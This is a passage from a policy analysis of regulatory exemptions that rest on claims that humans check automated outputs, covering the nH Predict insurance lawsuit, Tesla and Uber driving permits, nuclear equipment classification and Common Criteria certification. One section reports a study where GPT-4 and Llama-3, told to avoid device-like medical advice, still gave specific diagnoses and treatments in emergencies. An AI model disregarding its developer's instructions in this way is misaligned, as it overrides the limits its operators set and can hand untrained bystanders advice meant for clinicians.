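These results answer part of Cooley's objection, because they show automation bias in medical staff and with recent technology. They also raise a problem for the FDA, which treats time pressure as the main reason a doctor might not review a recommendation. None of the studies simulated an emergency, and participants were free to disagree with the advice, yet many followed it when it was wrong, as did the volunteers given biased hiring advice. The evidence suggests that doctors with time to check often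 don't notice errors either.

### Language models that give device-like advice

General-purpose language models raise a different problem, because their developers may not intend them for medical use at all. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support*, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep GPT-4 and Llama-3 within the FDA's criteria for exempt software. They told the models to avoid device-like advice, then asked them about several medical situations.

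Both models complied when the question was about preventive care. In emergencies, after the basic instructions, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's contained device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment. The researchers judged the advice clinically appropriate, but some of it was suitable only for trained staff, not for a bystander.

A developer's instruction to a model is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do. The exact rates are a poor guide to current products, because both models are now several generations old. The researchers also applied the FDA's 2022 criteria. Under the 2026 guidance, the agency might not enforce the rules when a model gives a single recommendation in a routine case, but supporting an emergency decision would still be a device function. A developer that claims its medical chatbot meets the fourth criterion would need to publish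 the chatbot's instructions and test its answers in emergencies.

The FDA has changed its position on how much a product's stated purpose should count. Gonzalez and Newberger describe a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a wearable that estimates blood pressure. The company marketed the feature for general wellness, but the FDA said that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of the marketing. In guidance issued on 6 January 2026, the agency accepted that such measurements can be solely for wellness if the product meets certain conditions. For example, it must not prompt a specific clinical action, and any values that resemble clinical ones must be validated.

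### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit over health insurance shows that investigators can also examine a non-reliance claim by looking at how managers measure their staff. The case concerns insurance contracts, not the device exemption, but the company similarly claims that its software informs professionals who then decide for themselves.

The software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. According to the complaint, as Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarises it, the tool compares each patient with 6 million others in a database and produces a target discharge date.

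Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. One patient was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-facility care after about two and a half weeks, although a physical therapist's notes described his muscles as paralysed and weak. He stayed there for about another year until he died, and his family paid about $150,000.

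CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports that a naviHealth spokesperson called the tool "a guide" and said the company did not use it to make coverage decisions. The company has legal reasons to insist on this, because federal rules prohibit Medicare Advantage plans from basing decisions about medical necessity on an algorithm instead of the patient's own circumstances, and UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

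UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, work with patients and facilities. They may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot determine that care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who individually review the patient's clinical information.

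Even if this account is true, the tool could still influence who loses coverage. Coordinators choose which cases to approve and which to send to a physician, so an estimate that affects their choice also affects whose care a physician may deny. To rule this out, UnitedHealth would have to show what coordinators do when the estimate conflicts with the patient's condition.

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that the company told employees to adhere strictly to the algorithm's predictions and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. The news outlet STAT investigated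 the tool in 2023 and reported that employees were under pressure to use it to cut costs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*.

A 1% target would leave very little room for judgement. Suppose a coordinator has ten patients and the tool projects a 20-day stay for each, or 200 days in total. If the target applies to the total, she can exceed it by two days. If one patient needs five extra days, the other nine stays must be shorter than projected by at least three days combined. If the target applies to each patient, she can depart from each estimate by about five hours.

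Such a target would be strong evidence that managers wanted staff to follow the estimates, and would be hard to reconcile with calling the tool a guide. It would not by itself prove that the tool changed any particular decision. Stays could match the estimates because the estimates were accurate, and physicians might have ignored the target even if coordinators did not. The evidence that the tool changed decisions would be stronger if stays had moved closer to the estimates after managers introduced the target, with no change in the patients or the tool.

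The court has not decided whether UnitedHealth relied on nH Predict. It dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The magistrate judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) that the parties could argue later about whether the tool makes coverage determinations.

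The order gives the plaintiffs much of the evidence that could settle the question. UnitedHealth must produce records since November 2017 on how coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay were evaluated, paid and disciplined. It must also produce documents about whether its developers designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and about how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. The judge did not order it to hand over the source code or the underlying data. This division is sensible in a dispute about reliance, because the code would show how the tool calculates an estimate but not what employees do with it.

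UnitedHealth had objected to producing documents from before July 2019, when it began using the tool. The judge rejected the objection because changes in policies, incentives and denials around that date could be evidence of the tool's role. She cited a 2024 report in which Senate investigators wrote that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That comparison resembles a removal test, but naviHealth's staff and management arrived at the same time as its software, so any of them might have caused the increase.

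The most widely quoted figure in the case, a "90% error rate", is weaker evidence. The plaintiffs allege it based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and they also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 10,000 people received denials, about 20 would appeal and 18 would succeed. The other 9,980 denials could have a different error rate, for example because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Reversals also do not show whether the software caused the wrong denials.

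The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in September 2026. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

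## Driver-assistance systems and California's permits for autonomous vehicles

California's rules for self-driving cars depend on a driver, much as the exemption for medical software depends on a doctor whom the developer expects to check its output. If a car's maker says that a person must watch the road at all times, the system counts as driver assistance, and the car can use public roads without the permit that an autonomous vehicle needs. The maker is in effect claiming that safe driving does not rely on the software alone, because the driver will catch its mistakes.

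### How the driver's role sets the level

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. California regulates Levels 3, 4 and 5 as autonomous.

| Level | What the software does | What the person must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly and correct mistakes |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the software asks |
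| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely if something fails | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

Suppose two makers install identical software that can follow a route through a city. The maker that tells customers to watch the road throughout has made a Level 2 car, and the maker that tells them they may read until a chime sounds has made a Level 3 car. The SAE standard treats a level as a statement of what the maker intends, and says that no complete set of tests could verify the level.

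A maker that overstates its software's level of automation will be found out when the software fails while the driver is reading. Understating the level doesn't carry this risk, because the maker can tell drivers to watch the road however good the software is.

### What the permit requires

California's Vehicle Code, as quoted in a bill before the California Legislature (2025), defines autonomous technology by its "capability to drive" without a person's active control or monitoring. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles, adopted its first testing rules in 2014 and a thorough revision, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, in April 2026. The table compares a Level 2 car with a car that a company tests under the revised rules with a driver on board.

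| | Test car with a permit | Level 2 car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may drive | A person the company has chosen and trained, with a good driving record | Anyone with a driving licence |
| Charging passengers | Prohibited | Possible with an ordinary passenger-transport permit |
| Crashes | The company reports them to the DMV and keeps 30 seconds of sensor data | The permit rules require no report |
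| Miles driven, hard braking and system failures | Monthly reports | No reports |
| Safety case | The company describes it when it applies | None |

Makers of Level 2 systems must still report certain crashes involving those systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator.

Until the revision, permit holders also had to report *disengagements*, the times when autonomous mode was switched off, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. The DMV dropped these reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Permit holders now report a takeover only if it was in response to a malfunction or degradation that stopped the software from driving reliably.

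There was a good argument for the change, since a cautious test driver would produce a worse record than a complacent one. But disengagements gave a rough idea of how often a car needed its driver. Under the new rule, a takeover before a doubtful left turn may go unreported.

### Uber's 16 cars in San Francisco

Uber put self-driving Volvos into service in San Francisco on 14 December 2016 without a permit, and the DMV ordered it to stop the same day. Uber refused, and Anthony Levandowski, a vice president in its self-driving group, told reporters that the regulation "doesn't apply to us" (Fortune, 2016). Twenty other companies, including Google, Ford and Tesla, already had permits for a total of 130 test cars.

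California's permit law covered cars that could drive without a human monitor. Uber argued that its cars could not operate without monitors because two of its engineers rode in every car, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *California lives up to its threat*. Reed (2016), in *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*, reports that Uber also compared its technology to features already in ordinary cars.

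On this reading, the testing permit would have covered almost nothing, because it was for cars that were not yet ready to drive alone, and the rules required a trained person behind the wheel. If the law did not apply to a car with a person monitoring it, the 20 companies that had obtained permits would not have needed them.

The California Attorney General (2016) demanded on 16 December that Uber remove the cars. Five days later the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16, saying it should not have issued them because the cars were not marked as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). This ground did not require the DMV to prove what the cars could do, and no court ruled on Uber's interpretation. Uber gave in and obtained a California permit in March 2017.

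The DMV later ruled out Uber's argument in its rules. Under the version in force before the latest revision, which a draft from the California DMV (2025) reproduces, a car still counted as an autonomous test vehicle when an employee was monitoring it. The 2026 rules keep this principle.

A human monitor is also useful only if she pays attention. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

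### What Tesla told the DMV

In October 2020, Tesla released a city-driving feature called "Autosteer on City Streets", also known as "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), to a limited number of employees and customers. Tesla had a testing permit but did not release the feature under it. According to a letter from NHTSA (2021), the feature drives to a destination that the driver chooses, and Tesla says it responds to stop signs and traffic signals and makes turns at intersections. If the car had been classed as an autonomous vehicle under test, it would have needed trained test drivers, so Tesla could not simply have sent the software to its customers.

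Tesla told the DMV in November 2020 that the software was "not capable of recognizing or responding" to emergency vehicles, construction zones, road debris, bad weather and several other things, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In a December letter quoted by The Deep Dive, Tesla lawyer Eric Williams added that the company did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility" for the whole driving task to the system, so the final release would still be Level 2.

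The DMV agreed. The Verge (2022) reported that the agency had seen a demonstration that November, consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, and found that the car could not safely do all of the driving on its own.

That finding supports an exemption less than it seems to, because a car under development usually cannot drive safely alone. Uber's cars presumably could not either, yet the DMV had treated them as autonomous. The companies differed more clearly in their declared goals. Uber was openly working towards cars without drivers, while Tesla had told the DMV in writing that it had no such plan for this feature. The exemption therefore depended heavily on the December letter.

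Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, described a different goal in public. In January 2021 he told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. On a call in March, the DMV asked CJ Moore, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, about Musk's claims. According to the department's notes, as reported by The Verge (2021), Musk's statement "does not match engineering reality" and Tesla was at Level 2.

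Moore was a good source on what the software could do, but a less obvious one on what Tesla was trying to build, which was largely up to Musk. Their accounts are consistent if Musk was talking about a later product, and Tesla did promise to seek the right permits before it put any Level 3 feature on public roads. But in that case the exemption lasts only as long as the two products remain distinct, and Tesla was improving the existing feature through software updates.

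The DMV reopened the question after State Senator Gonzalez asked about videos of the feature in use. She acknowledged that she did not know whether the videos were authentic or how the cars performed overall. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, replied in January 2022 that the department would require permits if the feature's capabilities met the legal definition. In February 2026, the DMV still described Tesla's cars as not autonomous.

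Tesla has a reasonable case. The person behind the wheel of a Level 2 car is legally the driver and responsible for what it does. An attentive driver can also correct mistakes that would cause a crash in an empty car, so the same software poses less risk with supervision. Tesla disclosed the feature's limits to the DMV in some detail. And if every car that steers and brakes for its driver needed a testing permit, ordinary owners could not use systems that many carmakers sell. These arguments justify a separate category for supervised systems, but they do not establish that owners actually supervise them.

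### The case over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The DMV also took action against Tesla's advertising, arguing that names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and the descriptions that went with them, could make buyers think the cars drove themselves. In December 2025 an administrative law judge found that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" broke state law. The judge called for 30-day suspensions of Tesla's licences, but the DMV instead gave the company 60 days to correct its marketing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Stock Slips After-Hours*. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California.

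Tesla now sells the city-driving feature in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It has renamed the feature "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

The naming case is consistent with the permit exemption because both assume that the cars are not autonomous. The DMV treated the advertising as a false description of a Level 2 car, not as evidence that Tesla was building a more automated one. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a developer's marketing helps define a system's intended purpose, so a company that advertised one use and declared another would weaken its claim to an exemption.

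Marketing can also change what drivers do. Someone who believes her car drives itself has less reason to watch the road, even if the manual tells her to. The new name may help, but the DMV's remedy concerned Tesla's wording, and Tesla did not have to show that drivers paid more attention afterwards.

### Whether drivers supervise the car

The most direct evidence would be measurements of where drivers look. In 2021, MIT researchers who had recorded Tesla owners found that the drivers looked at the road less just before switching Autopilot off than just after. This comparison is a kind of removal test, and it shows that the drivers behaved differently with the software on. But a driver who looks away more often may still look back in time.

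According to IBTimes, Musk wrote in March 2021 that about 2,000 owners had the FSD beta, that Tesla had withdrawn it from drivers who paid too little attention, and that there had been no accidents. Tesla must therefore have had some way to measure attention. Even if the accident record is accurate, it reflects both the software and the removal of the least attentive drivers, so it is not evidence of how the feature would perform with drivers who do not supervise it.

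NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. These findings are good evidence that some drivers relied on the software when they should not have, but they don't show how often, because nobody reports the cases where a driver was watching and braked in time.

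Crash totals can hide growing reliance. In a hypothetical example, an owner drives 12,000 miles a year in a car that makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. She expects trouble and catches 95% of the 12 mistakes, which leaves 0.6 uncaught a year. An update then cuts the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles. She gets used to a car that drives well and catches only half of the 1.2 mistakes, which again leaves 0.6 uncaught, so her risk is unchanged even though she supervises the car far less effectively.

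Figures on use are less informative. Some owners use FSD for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), but they may watch the road throughout or hardly at all. Genuine videos from owners can prove that a particular kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is, because people tend to post unusual drives.

To test the claim properly, a regulator would need to know how often drivers correct the car and how often they would miss a mistake. Cars can log corrections. Researchers could measure missed mistakes by giving participants weeks to get used to the software, then making it fail without warning on a test track or in a simulator.

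### What the 2026 rules changed

The revised rules make it easier for the DMV to look beyond a maker's own description of a car. They now define an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. To decide whether a car qualifies, the department may use any relevant information, including demonstrations by the maker, reports from other regulators and media sources. In its 2025 proposal, the DMV also deleted a passage in the commercial deployment rules that had expressly excluded driver-assistance systems, although Level 2 remains outside the definition.

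Uber would have found its argument much harder to make under this text, since it was openly trying to build cars that needed no driver. Tesla's position is less clear. Musk's public forecasts could now be evidence, and so could Tesla's small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, which uses cars equipped with FSD. Tesla could answer that both concern a different service from the feature it sells in California, which requires supervision. It could also point out that another sentence in the definition still requires the car to be capable of operating without a person's control or monitoring.

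The rules therefore allow a wider range of evidence on what a car can do and what its maker wants it to do, but the classification still does not depend on how people use the car. If owners routinely stopped watching the road in a car that was neither designed nor able to drive itself, it would remain a Level 2 car and its maker would not need a permit.

### Paid rides with a supervising driver

In July 2025 Tesla began offering a service it called "robotaxi" in the San Francisco Bay Area, with human drivers using its driver-assistance system, FSD. Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026) reports that Tesla has only the entry-level DMV permit and has not applied for any other. Tesla does not need another DMV permit for these rides. Pat Tsen, deputy executive director of the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services, said that "Tesla is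 not operating an autonomous vehicle service". The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms* reports that the regulator considers the person behind the wheel the driver, not a safety monitor.

Tesla operates under the kind of permit that limousine firms use. Waymo and Zoox, which run autonomous services, must give the commission detailed data on their trips, including miles travelled, stoppages and remote interventions. Tesla does not have to, and it opposed extending this requirement to Level 2 systems, saying that would be burdensome. The DMV's new rules do not change the commission's requirements (Covington, 2026).

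The lower level also lets Tesla charge for rides that it would have to give away if it were testing the same cars under a DMV permit. But a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing under a permit before it can apply to test without a driver, and Tesla had recorded 562 miles since 2016 and none since 2019. Waymo recorded more than 13 million miles before it won approval in 2023 to charge for driverless rides. Tesla has questioned the need for minimum mileages and for testing on California's roads.

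The claim that a person supervises the car is more believable for this service than for private owners, because Tesla can train its drivers, watch them and replace those who do not pay attention. The claim would also be easier to check, because Tesla could count how often drivers correct the software on each trip and compare the counts from month to month. If corrections became very rare, regulators would have reason to ask whether the driver was still supervising and whether the car still belonged at Level 2. Neither the DMV nor the commission requires Tesla to report these counts.

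## Nuclear equipment and security products left outside the checks

Like California's permit rules for cars, US nuclear rules can relax checks on equipment because of a claim that it is not relied on. The equipment is mostly pumps, valves and electrical parts, not AI. But a power plant must first analyse what would happen if the equipment failed, and must then keep collecting data that could prove its finding wrong. None of the AI rules described so far requires this kind of measurement.

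### Items relied on for safety at fuel facilities

Operators of US plants that enrich uranium or make reactor fuel must declare what they rely on for safety. They do this through an *integrated safety analysis*, which identifies possible accidents and the "items relied on for safety" that prevent them or limit their consequences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear sites, added this requirement to its rules (10 CFR Part 70) in September 2000.

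US federal regulations, as published on eCFR, require the operator to include on this list every control it needs to meet the facility's safety limits. A control can be a piece of equipment or a procedure that workers follow. The operator must keep each item available and reliable, which the regulations define as doing its job when needed under the credible conditions in the analysis.

An operator can leave a control off the list, and so avoid these duties, if the safety analysis does not need it. By leaving it off, the operator in effect claims that the analysis does not rely on it. Suppose a tank of uranium solution has an automatic shut-off valve, an overflow alarm and a rule that a second worker checks the level. If the valve and the second worker's check are enough to meet the limits, the alarm can stay off the list. A reviewer can check this by working through the analysis without the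 alarm. If the operator later cites the alarm as a reason to accept a less reliable valve, the operator is relying on the alarm and has to list it and take on the duties that keep it reliable.

### Four classes of power-plant equipment

Nuclear power plants traditionally divided their equipment into "safety-related" and everything else. The division was based on a fixed set of accidents that regulators required every plant to withstand, and it predates much operating experience. By the time of the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), an industry document, US reactors had run for more than 2,700 reactor-years. Analysts using data from that experience found that some safety-related equipment had little effect on risk, while some equipment without the label had a large effect.

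In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components for Nuclear Power* (2004) introduced section 50.69, a voluntary rule that lets a plant reclassify its equipment. The rule concerns "special treatment", meaning requirements beyond normal industrial practice that give extra assurance that equipment will work.

| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
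| --- | --- | --- |
| High safety significance | Class 1: keeps its special treatment | Class 2: the plant must ensure that it performs as the risk analysis assumes |
| Low safety significance | Class 3: loses most special treatment, but the plant must still test it and correct faults | Class 4: loses the same requirements, with no replacement for them |

A non-reliance claim relaxes the requirements most for Class 3 equipment. According to eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components for nuclear power*, the plant no longer has to apply the full nuclear quality-assurance programme to this equipment, use the older rule's method to prove that its electrical parts can survive accident conditions, or report certain events that involve it. The plant must still keep the equipment working, inspect and test it periodically, and have "reasonable confidence"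 that it could do its job in an accident.

The plant classifies its own equipment, as DHS classifies its own AI tools, but it must use a method that the regulator has approved through a change to the plant's licence. It must also record the basis for each classification before it drops any requirement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection procedure *10 CFR 50.69 Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components* (2021) directs inspectors to verify that the plant's programme matches what the commission approved.

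A plant that starts to classify a system must classify all of it, so it can't pick out only the valves that are expensive to test. But it chooses which systems to classify, and the Nuclear Energy Institute advises plants to choose based on the expected benefit. Plants therefore have little reason to examine a system where they expect to find equipment that needs more attention.

### Two measures of how much a component matters

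The classification depends on a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model of how faults could combine to cause an accident. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission glossary gives the example of a parachute jump. The main parachute may open or fail, and if it fails, the reserve may open or fail. Only the path where both fail ends in death, and its probability depends on how often each parachute fails. A power-plant model has far more paths, and its main result is the *core damage frequency*, the estimated number of accidents per year that would damage the reactor's core.

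Analysts use the model to calculate two measures for each component:

Fussell-Vesely importance = risk from failure combinations that include the component ÷ total risk

risk achievement worth = risk with the component failed ÷ baseline risk

The second is a removal test on a model of the plant instead of the plant itself. In the Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline, a component is a candidate for high significance if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth is above 2. Analysts apply the same cut-offs to the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material.

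Suppose a plant has a baseline core damage frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 100,000 years. Failure combinations that include a certain valve contribute 4 × 10⁻⁸ of this. If the valve were certain to fail, the total would rise to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Then:

Fussell-Vesely importance = (4 × 10⁻⁸) ÷ (1 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.004

risk achievement worth = (1.8 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ (1 × 10⁻⁵) = 1.8

Both results are below the cut-offs, so the valve is a candidate for low significance.

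The guideline uses two measures because a component can score low on one and high on the other. The valve in the example fails about once in every 200 times the plant needs it. Suppose another part fails only once in 100,000 times, but its failure would make core damage ten times as likely. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is about 0.0001 because it almost never fails, but its risk achievement worth is 10. The plant should keep testing that part because its contribution to risk is low only as long as it stays that reliable.

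A component that passes both cut-offs still has to pass several other checks before the plant can relax its treatment:

- Analysts rerun the model with all human-error rates at the high end of their plausible range, then at the low end, and do the same for failures with a shared cause.
- They assess fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown periods separately, so that a large risk from one source does not hide a component's importance in another.
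- They check how many independent backups would remain if the component failed.
- A panel of the plant's experts reviews the result and asks, for instance, whether the emergency procedures name the component as the only way to do something.

The panel can raise a low rating, but it can't lower a high one that comes from the main risk model or from the check on backups. If a plant has no full risk model for a hazard such as fire, it may use a simpler screening method. Any equipment that the screening relies on keeps its special treatment, so a plant that knows less about its risks gets less relief.

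### When minor components back each other up

Each measure describes one component while the rest of the plant works as usual, so it can understate the importance of two components that do the same job. Suppose a parachutist tests the loss of her main parachute and finds that the reserve saves her, then tests the loss of the reserve and finds that the main parachute is enough. She would be wrong to conclude that she can stop inspecting both.

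A second hypothetical plant also has a baseline of 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year. An electric pump in one system and a steam-driven pump in another can each cool the reactor after a fault that occurs once in 1,000 years. Each pump fails 0.5% of the time, independently of the other, and the core is damaged only if both fail. Each has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.0025 and a risk achievement worth of 1.5, so both pass.

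| Change to the pumps | Core damage frequency compared with the baseline |
| --- | --- |
| One pump is out of action | 1.5 times |
| Both pumps are out of action | 101 times |
| One pump fails five times as often | 1% higher |
| Both pumps fail five times as often | 6% higher |

A real plant would have more backups than this, and the check on remaining backups would probably catch such a simple case. The problem is harder to see by inspection when a plant has hundreds of low-rated components in many systems.

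The guideline adds a separate measure for failures shared by similar components in the same system. In its example, losing one valve multiplies the risk by at most 1.7, which is below the cut-off, but a shared fault that stops all three similar valves from opening multiplies it by 54. The cut-off for shared failures is 20, so all three valves are candidates for high significance.

The plant must also run a joint sensitivity study, in which analysts raise the failure rates of all the low-rated components at once, for example by a factor of three to five, and recalculate the risk. Section 50.69 requires reasonable confidence that any increase in risk is small. If the increase is too large, the plant may have to use a stricter cut-off and move some components back to the high class. Less careful purchasing and testing under the exemption could make many components somewhat less reliable. The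 study models this effect rather than the complete removal of the components, because the plant will keep them.

The choice of factor has been contentious. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, the commission's advisory committee found the justification for a factor of five in an earlier draft weak. The final guideline also lets a plant consider the permitted risk increase when it chooses the factor, so a plant could pick a lower factor in order to pass. A second condition limits this by requiring that the plant's monitoring be able to detect a deterioration of that size, so a plant that assumes only a doubling of failures needs monitoring sensitive enough to detect a doubling.

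The joint study depends on what the risk model includes. In its 2006 guide, which endorsed the industry's method for trial use, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that risk models typically leave out known forms of wear and faults shared by several systems. If a plant bought the same cheap switch for ten systems, a defect in the switch could disable components that the model treats as independent. The study would not reveal this, so the commission expects the plant to find such faults through testing and correct them.

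The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the industry's safety record, argued more broadly that nuclear risk assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. The reruns with higher human-error rates only partly address this objection, because the whole range of rates considered plausible could be too low.

Regulators are still examining the limits of judging components one at a time. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, asked in August 2023 for approval of a new method for pipes and other parts that hold pressure. One of the method's criteria for rating a part low is that the part's individual contribution to core damage is below 1 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Ferrante records in *RAI Responses on TR 3002025288* that the commission's staff asked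 how the method accounts for high-consequence scenarios. At the plant in the examples, a part just below that limit would account for nearly 10% of the total risk, and five such parts could account for nearly half.

### How later failures can overturn the classification

Plants must review their classifications at least once every two refuelling outages, based on plant changes and equipment performance data. If it turns out that a low-rated component could stop an important safety function, the guideline calls for an immediate review.

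For routine monitoring, the plant groups similar low-rated components, such as all its motor-operated valves, and compares their failures with the expected number. If failures exceed twice that number, staff must investigate. This threshold is set below the factor in the joint study so the plant can act before reliability falls to the level the study assumed.

The commission doubted that this trigger would be practical for components that rarely fail, and a calculation supports its doubt. Suppose a plant tests 50 valves four times each between reviews and expects one test in 1,000 to fail. The expected number of failures is 0.2, so a single failure exceeds the trigger. Even if the valves have not deteriorated, there is an 18% chance of at least one failure. If their failure rate has tripled, the chance is only 45%, so the plant would probably see no failures. Plants can get better evidence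 by pooling data over longer periods or with other plants, provided that the equipment and its treatment are similar.

Even with this weakness, the tests on Class 3 equipment preserve evidence that may be missing under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, which frees deployers from having to keep logs.

### Common Criteria and the vendor's boundary

In security certification, the party being examined has more control over what examiners look at. The *Common Criteria* is an international standard for evaluating IT products such as firewalls and operating systems, and more than 30 countries recognise its certificates. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes how evaluations go wrong, based partly on Patel's own experience at an accredited US laboratory.

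The vendor writes a *Security Target*, which lists the product's security claims and specifies the part to be evaluated. A laboratory tests that part against those claims, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. The laboratory examines nothing else, so a vendor can obtain a certificate without having the product's most-used features evaluated.

For example, a vendor might leave a firewall's remote-management page outside the boundary. This would be harmless if the page could not affect the firewall's protection. But if an attacker could use the page to change the firewall's rules, the protection would depend on a feature the laboratory had not evaluated. To support the exclusion, someone would need to attack the page and check whether the certified functions still worked.

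A vendor can also assign a security function to the product's surroundings. The Security Target might state that the customer's directory of users will handle logins. The laboratory then assumes that logins are secure and does not test them. The vendor admits that the product relies on the directory, but nobody evaluates the directory. Patel writes that each such assumption may be reasonable, but enough of them can leave an evaluation with little substance.

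The US scheme limits what a vendor can exclude. It requires the Security Target to match a published set of requirements for that type of product exactly, so a firewall maker cannot drop a requirement that its product fails. Certifiers sometimes object to a boundary too. Patel cites a Security Target whose revision history shows that the vendor expanded the boundary in response to certifiers' comments. A careful buyer can find the exclusions in the Security Target, which is public, but buyers rarely check them, and the laboratory's detailed technical report stays private. The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a commercial reason not to be too demanding.

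Patel does not say how often vendors draw the boundary too narrowly. His own experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, though he supports his account with public documents. The scheme itself creates the risk, even if most vendors draw sensible boundaries, because a certificate looks the same whether the boundary is wide or narrow.

Nuclear plants must classify whole systems and review their findings as equipment ages. A Common Criteria certificate, by contrast, covers one version of a product in one configuration, so a customer may have to give up the certified version to install a patch for a known security flaw.

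### What regulators of AI do not have

A regulator could not apply the cut-offs of 0.005 and 2 directly to AI, because it would first have to estimate the total risk they are measured against. Nuclear analysts estimate it with a model that outside experts review against accepted standards. They fill some gaps with expert judgement, but they broadly agree on which accidents to count and how equipment failures lead to them. No comparable model exists of how a visa office's software and staff produce a wrongful refusal, or how a CV parser and a recruiter together overlook a qualified nurse.

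Such a model would also be harder to build, because the failure rate of human review can depend on the performance of the system under review. The driver of a Level 2 car may stop watching the road as the software improves, whereas a pump does not become less reliable because another pump has been working well. Analysts would therefore have to measure the failure rate of human review again after each major update.

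Failure data are scarce for a related reason. Plants use many similar valves for decades, so past failures give a reasonable estimate of future ones, but a machine-learning component is effectively a new version whenever its developer changes its weights. Patel also points out that evaluators can test a conventional product against a list of claims, such as the encryption methods it supports, but a learned function has no such list, and evaluators tend to discover its typical failures rather than specify them in advance.

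The joint test is easier to adapt, because it does not need a complete risk model. Suppose a visa office uses a face matcher, a fraud score and a search tool that all tend to flag the same applications. Withholding any one of them changes only 10 decisions in 1,000, because officers get the warning from another, but withholding all three changes 150. The office could truthfully say of each tool that few decisions depend on it, and obtain three exemptions for tools that together affect 15% of its decisions. A removal test would reveal this combined effect only if the office withheld all three at once. Researchers face a similar difficulty with language models, in which one internal mechanism can take over from another that they have disabled.

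## Exemptions in the rules for the most capable AI models

A developer that wants an exemption for a very large AI model usually has to claim that the model is too weak to cause a disaster or no stronger than one already in circulation, whereas a visa office describes how its officers use a tool. Reliance matters little under the rules for these models, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if its developer never uses it for that.

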